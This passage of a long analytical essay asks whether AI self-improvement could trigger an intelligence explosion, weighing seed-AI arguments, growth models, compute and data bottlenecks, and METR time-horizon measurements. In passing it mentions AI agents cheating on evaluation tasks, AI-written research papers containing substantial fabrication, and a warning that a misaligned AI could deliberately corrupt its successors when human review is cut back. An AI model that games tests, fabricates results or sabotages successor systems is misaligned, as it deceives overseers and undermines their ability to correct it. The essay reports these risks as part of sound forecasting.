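The ratios vary widely because the number of weights depends on a setting. In microgpt, each symbol and each position in a name has a list of 16 numbers. If *d* is the length of these lists, the network's single layer has 12*d*² weights, or 3,072. The tables that convert symbols and positions into numbers and back have another 70*d*, or 1,120, for a total of 4,192. Increasing the list length from 16 to 32 raises the total to 14,528 without adding a line of code.

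Having more weights does not by itself make a model capable, since an untrained network has as many as a trained one. The model's abilities also cannot be in the 600 lines of nanoGPT, because training does not change that code.

### What the short programs leave out

A frontier company's code is far longer than any of these. Like the Apertus team's code, it has to prepare data and manage a cluster, but it also has to serve the finished model to millions of people. Karpathy notes that a wrong setting can waste millions of dollars. All this code is as brittle as any other code, but Karpathy replies that none of it changes the core algorithm.

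A language model's code does not have to grow with the number of things the model can do. An expert system needs new rules for every subject, but a language model can learn both chemistry and Portuguese with the same training code, given suitable text. The engineering work grows mainly with the number of machines and users, and programmers had solved that kind of problem before.

Another objection is that nobody can read the result. Lanier complained in 2000 that many AI researchers hoped useful software would evolve and no longer cared how it might work. Engineers could at least read Koza's evolved circuits, because his programs used the same components and diagrams that engineers do, but a list of a billion weights is much harder to read.

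People can train and use a model without understanding it, but their lack of understanding makes the model harder to fix. A developer who finds an unwanted behavior usually can't correct it by replacing a line of code, as a programmer could, and has to train the model again and test whether the behavior has gone. The tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, which was Parnas's complaint about conventional programs. Growing a system removes much of the brittleness but makes it no easier to be sure what the system will do.

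I. J. Good's successors have least reason to dismiss the objection that people produced the training data. microgpt would have nothing to learn without 32,000 names that people made up and wrote down, and larger models depend on trillions of tokens of books, web pages and code. In a sense, people unintentionally wrote the starting software over several centuries.

This is a good reason not to describe language models as having grown from nothing. But it does not make Lanier's argument sound, because the people who wrote the text did not need to know how to build an AI. Kurzweil expected to get the methods of human intelligence from brain scans, and developers got much of what they needed from text that people had written. Models also depend less on that text during reinforcement learning, when they learn from their own attempts, though somebody still has to supply the tasks and the scoring.

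### What became of Lanier's first premise

Someone still has to write the starting software, but deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, makes that premise matter much less. People have shown they can write a program that learns abilities they still cannot write out themselves.

Deep learning also undermined his claim about hardware. A learning program can turn more computing and data into a more capable model, so faster chips did lead to better software once people had such a program. The same is true of his argument that a fast-changing layer cannot change very much, which deep learning undermined as well. A model's weights go from random numbers to something that can write a working program over days or weeks, while its code stays the same.

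Growing a capable system is not enough to make it improve itself. However long microgpt trained, it would keep generating names and learning by the rule Karpathy gave it. To start Good's process, a grown system would have to produce a better learning process. That means writing training code, which is ordinary software and as brittle as Lanier described.

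## Whether self-improvement has to wait for an AI that programs well

If an AI could write better training code, it could produce a better successor. People who conclude from this that self-improvement starts once AI programs well often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that good programming is necessary, so an AI that programs badly can't help improve AI. The second is that it is sufficient, so nothing else has to be in place. The third is that there is a threshold below which AI adds nothing to its own progress and above which progress accelerates uncontrollably.

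Each of these could be true without the others. A fire needs oxygen, for example, but oxygen alone does not start one. There could also be a threshold in something other than programming, such as research judgement, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments deserve effort.

### Why there might be a threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves. A car factory makes cars, not car factories. But living things reproduce, and over many generations their descendants can become more complex. In work published in 1966, after his death, von Neumann described a machine that could do the same. It reads a description of any machine, builds that machine, and gives it a copy of the description. Given a description of itself, it reproduces. If somebody adds an extra part to that description, the offspring is more complex than the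 parent.

Yampolskiy quotes von Neumann's conclusion that machines below a "critical size" can only build machines simpler than themselves, while above that size the process can become "explosive" if properly arranged.

This is a good argument that machines can build more complex machines, but von Neumann's machine builds whatever its description specifies and cannot invent a better description. In nature, better descriptions come from mutation and selection. The programs in Ray's Tierra could also copy themselves and mutate, and the best-known result was that they became shorter.

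Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed in the early 2000s that people write a "seed AI" that could understand and improve its own source code. Once it understood the code better than its programmers did, it would fix flaws they had missed, then use its improved mind to look for more. In *Hard Takeoff*, he thought this process was unlikely to be gradual because that would take an "exactly right law of diminishing returns". The process would soon die out if each improvement led to much smaller ones, and would speed up rapidly if each led to larger ones.

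In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) tried to work out the level of ability at which a learning program can improve itself without limit, which he called "universality". Many AI researchers doubted that any such level existed, and called the hope of reaching it the "bootstrap fallacy". For decades, one program after another had learned for a while and then stalled, which supported their doubt. These programs included Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which Hall thought had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted. Animals also stall; chimpanzees, for example, learn a great deal but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee.

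Hall argued that the level exists by comparing humans with chimpanzees and Neanderthals. There were only about 100,000 chimpanzees, while people, with nearly the same genes, had spread over the whole planet. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Hall thought that only a difference in kind could explain such a huge difference in results, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would be enough to explain it.

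I don't think a difference in kind is necessary, though.

 

A small difference in degree can have the same effect. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* gives the example of a virus. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak soon ends, but at 1.1 it can spread through a whole population. Human culture might work similarly if each useful idea began to lead to slightly more than one other.

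Hall's favourite argument was that science as a whole overcomes the limits of individual scientists. One person has a limited memory, gets old, and may cling to a wrong theory for life, but other people have different biases, and some of them turn out to be right. Hall concluded that the average person may be just below universality while the scientific community is above it. Unlimited self-improvement would therefore need a whole community of AIs as good as research scientists.

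A company could run thousands of copies of one AI, but the copies would share the same biases, so they might all get stuck on the same problems.

### Hall's Catch-22

Yampolskiy reports another of Hall's arguments, from 2008. Hall called self-improvement a kind of "Catch 22" because an AI would already need more than human ability to start improving itself, but it was supposed to get that ability by improving itself.

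Part of the reason, according to another argument Yampolskiy takes from Hall, is that an AI trying to improve its own hardware would be competing with companies like Intel, which are far better at it. An AI with the ability of one good engineer would contribute only as much as one more engineer, so it would do better to earn money from useful work and buy the improvements.

This is a serious problem for a seed AI working alone. It is much less of a problem for an AI company, where the AI can be useful as one more engineer. It doesn't have to outdo the people working on it, because its work adds to theirs.

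### What AI can contribute before it programs well

Yampolskiy calls this shared improvement "indirect" because the system isn't responsible for all the changes to itself. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, observed that people can usefully hand over more actions and decisions as systems get smarter. The AI's share of the work can therefore start near zero and grow.

AI does not need to program well to help improve AI, and it was already helping before it could program. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, lists some early cases. In 2016, researchers used AI to find better ways of adjusting a neural network's weights during training. In 2022, another system found more efficient ways of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Both contributions were minor, and neither system could have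 written an ordinary program on request.

Part of the dispute is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Ord applies the term to a process even if people still do almost all the work. If the term covers only a process that runs without people, the AI does have to program well, because it has to write and repair the training code itself.

Few people on either side expected programming ability to arrive the way it did, either. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), Hall thought a program that "learns and extends itself" could easily come within a decade. But in the 2007 paper he called automatic programming one of the least developed parts of AI, and predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

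Language models reversed this order. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could write simple programs although its developers had not specifically trained it to, because the web text it had learned to predict included some code. They built it without first solving automatic programming, which the seed AI plan seemed to require.

Developers soon began training models on code deliberately. Reinforcement learning suits programming well because a computer can run a program and check the result. Demand for coding assistants also gave developers a reason to keep improving models' programming ability long before it was good enough to help much with AI research.

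### Whether rewriting source code still matters

A seed AI could find a bad rule in its reasoning and replace it, because its reasoning would be in its source code. A language model's abilities are in its weights, so the model could read every line of its training code without finding out why it makes mistakes in geometry. Some people conclude that the old argument for self-improvement doesn't apply to deep learning at all.

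The usual reply is that weights are like machine code. Programmers improve machine code by changing the source code and recompiling it, and an AI could likewise edit the training code and train a new model.

The comparison is right about where to make changes, but it makes the job sound too easy. A compiler usually finishes in seconds or minutes, and the programmer knows roughly what the new program will do. Training a large model can take months, and its developers often can't predict which abilities will improve. An AI might learn to predict the effects of direct edits to the weights, but this would help only if the prediction took less computation than the training it replaced.

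Source code still matters, but improving it is more like experimental science than introspection. The AI has to propose a change, train a model (usually a small one at first), and measure the result. This weakens the claim that good programming is sufficient, because an AI could implement every proposal perfectly and still propose the wrong changes.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, lists "Imagining AI research is just programming" among the mistakes Ord sees most often in forecasts. Ord also said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

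Hall's paper adds that if people can build an AI exactly as intelligent as themselves, that AI can build another of the same level, but it doesn't follow that any of them can build something better. Speed would not necessarily help. Hall calculated that ten years of Moore's law would make a human-level AI 1,000 times as fast as a person, so that it could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's work in a couple of weeks. If it had only average ability, it might do an enormous amount of work without ever improving itself.

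### A small model of the loop

Some simple arithmetic shows how the gradual view and the threshold view fit together. Suppose an AI improves by one unit, and that each gain makes possible a further gain *r* times as large. The total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5, for example, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total approaches 2. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. At *r* = 1.2, it is about 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty.

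*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that the loop might converge, as it does here at 0.5, because further improvements probably take more effort as AI gets better. Yudkowsky's view also makes sense in this model. If the AI works alone, the process either dies out or grows faster and faster, unless *r* is very close to 1.

But people work alongside AI. Suppose they add one unit of gain in every round, and this gain feeds the loop too. The gain in each round is then 1 plus *r* times the gain in the round before.

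| Round | Gain at *r* = 0.5, AI alone | Gain at *r* = 0.5, with people | Gain at *r* = 1.2, AI alone | Gain at *r* = 1.2, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.44 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 2.07 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 5.16 | 25.96 |

In the model, the loop can't keep itself going until *r* reaches 1, but it can speed up progress a lot below that threshold as long as people keep working. At *r* = 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast as people could manage by themselves. At 0.8 it becomes five times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times. If the people stopped, the gains would shrink towards nothing.

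It would also be hard to notice when *r* crosses 1. With people contributing, the gain in the fifth round is about 4.5 at *r* = 0.95 and 5.5 at *r* = 1.05. Only the first process will level off, but a rough measurement could easily fail to distinguish them. Ord makes a similar point about more general models, in which measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

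One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that if the intelligence explosion had to wait for an AI clever enough to rewrite an AI textbook, people might get years or decades of warning. The model partly supports this, since progress should speed up before the self-improvement loop can run alone, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long the warning would last.

The model's biggest simplification is that *r* stays the same. In reality, *r* could rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall as the easy improvements run out.

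It also assumes that someone can measure a "unit" of improvement. Ord uses chess to show why this is difficult. Suppose a program gains 100 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system, in every round. Its gains are equal, so *r* = 1. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Each 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.78, so if strength is measured by the odds, *r* is about 1.78. The same program improves without limit on both scales, but its progress looks steady in Elo points and explosive in odds.

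### How long each round takes

The model's unit of time is the round, which could last a minute or ten years. At *r* = 1.2 without people, three years give a total gain of 3.64 with yearly rounds and about 3,500 with monthly rounds. At *r* = 0.5, faster rounds only bring the AI to its limit of 2 sooner.

Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time". An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but developing a better way to train a model on text takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the finest chip patterns could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

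Generation time also determines whether growth could, in theory, become infinite by a particular date. Ord describes a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years.

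If each round instead takes a year, the AI will have completed only a finite number of rounds at any point, so its ability stays finite however large the gains are. Shortening the rounds is not always enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds never fit into a finite time. Ord proves that infinite growth needs rounds that shorten fast enough and gains whose total has no ceiling, though the individual gains don't have to get bigger.

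Rounds of self-improvement cannot keep getting shorter forever, because some steps always take time. Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would begin at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally level off.

Even a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. Ord points out that it would pack a decade of progress into each year, leaving society far less time to respond. In the small model, the speed-up reaches tenfold at *r* = 0.9, while the AI still depends on people. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

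## The case that code is not what limits AI progress

In the small model of the self-improvement loop, the number *r* determined whether each gain led to a larger one. Programming skill affects *r*, but so do the supply of chips for experiments, the data to learn from, the judgement to choose between ideas, and the number of good ideas left to find. If any of these is scarce enough, progress might barely speed up even if an AI could write flawless code.

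### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding takes up half the time in AI research and AI makes coding ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, research would only be twice as fast, as Brooks's formula for better tools also implies. After the tenfold speed-up, coding takes about 9% of the remaining time, so an even better AI programmer could save little more time.

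The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same arithmetic against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that one step that is hard to speed up is enough to hold back the whole process.

The arithmetic is correct, but *p* can change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses AI's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes half the time. Each doubling of it would let AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people's share started at half, it would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two, and Amdahl's limit would rise from 2 to 5 to 12.5.

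That estimate relies on 96 test tasks and on the assumption that a task is hard for AI only because it takes people a long time. An hour spent deciding whether a project deserves a year of work might be harder to automate than a week of programming.

### Chiang and Chollet on bottlenecks

In a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared a self-improving AI to a compiler that compiles itself. The comparison fails if an AI can write itself better source code, but Chiang also has an argument that does not depend on it. According to the blog post *Until Its Time Comes*, he thinks recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals.

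François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made a similar argument in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that no single person could build an AI from nothing, because it takes a civilisation, with its books, mathematics and computers. He therefore saw no reason why a single AI should be able to build a better one.

He also pointed out that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Better factory robots can build better factory robots, and a larger empire can conquer more land, but something else always limits the growth. In *François Chollet*, an interview on the AI Podcast, he said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His main example was science. He thought it progressed at a roughly constant speed, and that physics did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

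The most detailed answer is *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI argued that a single system can sometimes outdo a civilisation, because the program AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself for three days and surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over many generations. MIRI also noted that the world economy has grown exponentially despite all its bottlenecks, because people work hard to get around them.

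These are good replies to Chollet's general claims, but they do not show that an explosion is likely. A computer can play a game of Go and learn who won quickly and with little computing power, whereas testing a new way to train a large model may take thousands of chips and several weeks. Exponential growth is also not enough for an intelligence explosion, because it means growth by a steady percentage each year, and in an explosion that percentage would have to rise.

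### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

Chollet also wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. MIRI answered with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast but have the same computers, and guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. It also guessed that giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by at most five times.

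Amdahl's law rules out getting both gains if thinking and computing take up fixed shares of the time. A fiftyfold gain from faster thinking implies that thinking takes up about 98% of the time, which leaves at most 2% for computing. Computing would have to take up about 80% for faster computers to bring close to a fivefold gain. The guesses are consistent only if researchers change how they work to suit the resources they have. MIRI expected researchers who thought that fast to run smaller experiments that finished sooner.

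Economists call it substitution when more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. More code and more thought can substitute for computing power to some extent, because a careful researcher can learn more from each experiment or try an idea on a small model first. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and it may be impossible to tell which without a large experiment.

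Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a firm uses about σ% more computing per researcher. Computing and researchers are good substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is 0, they are needed in fixed proportion, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

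Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory answers from the same 27 observations. Their first model counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and firms spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if computing could replace researchers.

The second model counts how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

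If σ is above 1, an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. If it is below 1, such an explosion could happen only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that human researchers could have set one off without AI's help.

The second model seems closer to how AI research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A different ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed the same for ten years,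 but nobody knows whether it did.

Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 for σ, with a range from 0 to 0.83, from an economic model of automation rather than estimating it. This σ measures something different, namely how well extra work on the tasks AI can do makes up for a shortage of work on the tasks only people can do. Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run the AI researchers but leaves out the chips needed for their experiments.

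Tadepalli's formula shows how much even imperfect substitution can matter. If AI can do a share *p* of the tasks and there is no limit on how much AI labour is available, research can speed up by at most

(1 − *p*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's limit, which is 2 if AI can do half the tasks and 10 if it can do nine tenths of them. When σ is 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370.

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and try to do without σ. They ask how much more productive research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating by itself if each point made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the gain since February 2025 at about 9% per point, even generously assuming that AI made research four times as productive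 while models gained 16 points. But that figure is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so it could be higher now.

More chips may also be needed to benefit from ideas that AI has already found. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a new method would be useless until somebody could afford a large enough run. However, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could also improve chip technology and chip production, although this progress would start more gradually.

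### Training data

A better learning program is of little use without new data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. For example, developers have filtered their training text more carefully and spent heavily on material for later stages of training. Better filtering probably gives only a one-time gain. After that, progress might depend on how quickly people could produce new material.

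AI may be able to produce much of it, though. AlphaGo Zero learned without any records of human games, and a coding model can practise on problems that another model has written. This works best when a program can check the answers.

A shortage of data might therefore affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at optimising its own training but slowly at messier work. That would be enough for Good's argument to hold, but the effects on the rest of the economy might be much smaller.

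### Research judgement

An AI with poor judgement could fill a data centre with well-coded experiments from which nobody learns anything, and running more copies of it might not help. It is hard to believe that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, but Tadepalli notes that standard growth models imply this.

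The AI agents of early 2026 had trouble using extra resources well. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave agents real AI research tasks and found that their results usually stopped improving after about nine hours. After that, the agents used much of their computing on retries, debugging and experiments similar to earlier ones. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research papers written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, received slightly lower average review scores when it had faster chips (4.26, down from 4.51). The researchers concluded that poor experiment design limited Codex's performance.

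In contrast, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that among runs with the same agent and model, those that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. However, an agent may continue because its search is already going well, so this does not show that more computing would have helped the runs that used less.

The best reply is that AI may be able to learn judgement like any other skill. People learn it by seeing which experiments work, and an AI company has records of far more experiments than anyone could run in a career. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which an April 2026 model beat people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's models from 2025.

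This suggests that AI can learn at least some research judgement. It will probably learn to choose the next experiment before it learns to choose a research programme. An agent can find out in a day whether a small experiment worked, but may have to wait two years to find out whether a research programme did.

### Human review

If AI writes code ten times as fast and people review it no faster, finished changes will pile up waiting for approval. Amdahl's law applies here, with review as the part that does not speed up.

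A company can avoid this by using AI reviewers, but so far they have been too generous. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, two automated reviewing systems rated AI-written papers more highly than human reviewers did. The papers also contained substantial fabrication, so they needed careful review.

A company can immediately end a shortage of reviewers, unlike a shortage of chips, by deciding to review less. That may be a bad decision. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that an AI with goals its developers did not intend could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it.

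### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and the remaining ones are harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because chip companies put far more money and people into research, while the productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because they too would have only the harder discoveries left to make.

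People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all this. When an AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so more researchers are looking for improvements even as these get harder to find. The explosion depends on whether each doubling of total research effort at least doubles the AI's efficiency.

Tadepalli estimates that it multiplies efficiency by about 2.1, barely enough, with a 95% range from about 1.4 to 5.7. An explosion in this model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, partly because the data are poor and come from the past. Learning how fast efficiency really improves would remove more of the uncertainty than learning all the other inputs combined.

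Thorstad's other objections are mostly about how long fast growth can last. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. It fitted the earlier data, but population growth then slowed. He also doubts that faster computers mean proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

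These are strong objections to the hypothesis Thorstad argues against, that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but they are much weaker against a burst of progress lasting a few years. Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond what people already know.

### If most progress is engineering

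Several of these limits would matter less if AI progress consisted mainly of small improvements. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to cut language models' training time by 1%. Small savings like this multiply. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. About 650 successive savings of 1% would have had the same effect.

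An AI doesn't need much judgement to find savings like these, because a program can measure whether training got faster. Many of these savings also need little computing power to test. For example, the slow mathematical function in the Apertus training code was the sort of problem an AI with ordinary judgement and a lot of patience might fix.

But some kinds of savings run out quickly. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve hold everything else back. A growth spurt could still be large, and it could last longer if AI learned to improve those parts as well.

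### How to find out which limits matter

Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest a version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped much more, computing power and labour would be poor substitutes for each other.

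Tests can also measure judgement separately from programming. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, one AI chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. The first AI has only 40 hours of chip time, so it can't make up for bad choices by trying everything.

Each limit would leave different evidence, and removing one may expose another, so researchers would have to keep checking.

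| Possible limit | Evidence that it is holding back progress |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Teams get many more AI researchers but the same chips, and make little extra progress |
| Training data | New training methods stop helping on existing data, but new data still brings large gains |
| Research judgement | Agents with plenty of chips and working code still choose worse experiments than human experts |
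| Human review | Finished work waits for approval, and progress speeds up when AI approves more of it |
| Ideas | Total research effort, including AI's, keeps doubling, but each doubling brings a smaller gain in efficiency |

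## Whether large software is hard by nature or only for people

Shortages of chips, data and judgement become the main limits on AI progress only if AI can write the software. Whether AI can do this depends on how much of the difficulty of large programs comes from human limits and how much from the programs themselves, a question Lanier left open.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measurements are the time horizons of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. The hours in a horizon are those a skilled person would need, and the AI usually finishes the same tasks several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a horizon:

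1. METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the length of some tasks without timing anyone.
2. The AI attempts each task six times, using a scaffold with suitable tools. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
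4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the horizon, the predicted chance of success is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, an AI with an eight-hour horizon has an 80% chance at a two-hour task and a 20% chance at a 32-hour one.

A model's 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

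In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On the coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

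We can roughly estimate an AI's brittleness from its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by assuming that every hour of a task carries the same risk of a mistake from which the AI never recovers. A one-hour horizon then implies a 50% risk per hour, and a 27-hour horizon implies about 2.5%. An AI could lower this risk by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and repairing more of them.

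The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", so the models are improving here too.

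Training probably explains much of the difference, because reinforcement learning depends on results that can be scored. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### How far to trust the time horizons

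Long tasks are expensive to time because somebody has to pay a skilled professional for days of work that may end in failure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, which made the estimates for the best models very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

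In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. METR's analysis treats these times as exact, although some are averages of a few attempts and others are guesses. When the reanalysis allowed for errors in them, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the 27-hour horizon, the true figure could be from about 12 to 62 hours.

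The trend is more robust than the horizons themselves because many errors affect every model in the same way. If all the human times were twice the correct length, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. An error that grew with the length of the task could change the trend. For instance, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

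ErnestScribbler also found that METR's method may underestimate AI. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that many people fail can look short if the few who succeed are quick. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

The same proportional increase in the horizon can also require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes, but above half an hour the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons required little gain in ability, but that does little to discredit the recent growth, which is all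 above half an hour.

The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to score the result. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an employee who already knows the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

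These ratios are shaky because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but other results suggest the gap is at least partly real. In follow-up work, METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when a program checks it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, although two of them had the highest scores on its index.

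### A compiler written by sixteen agents

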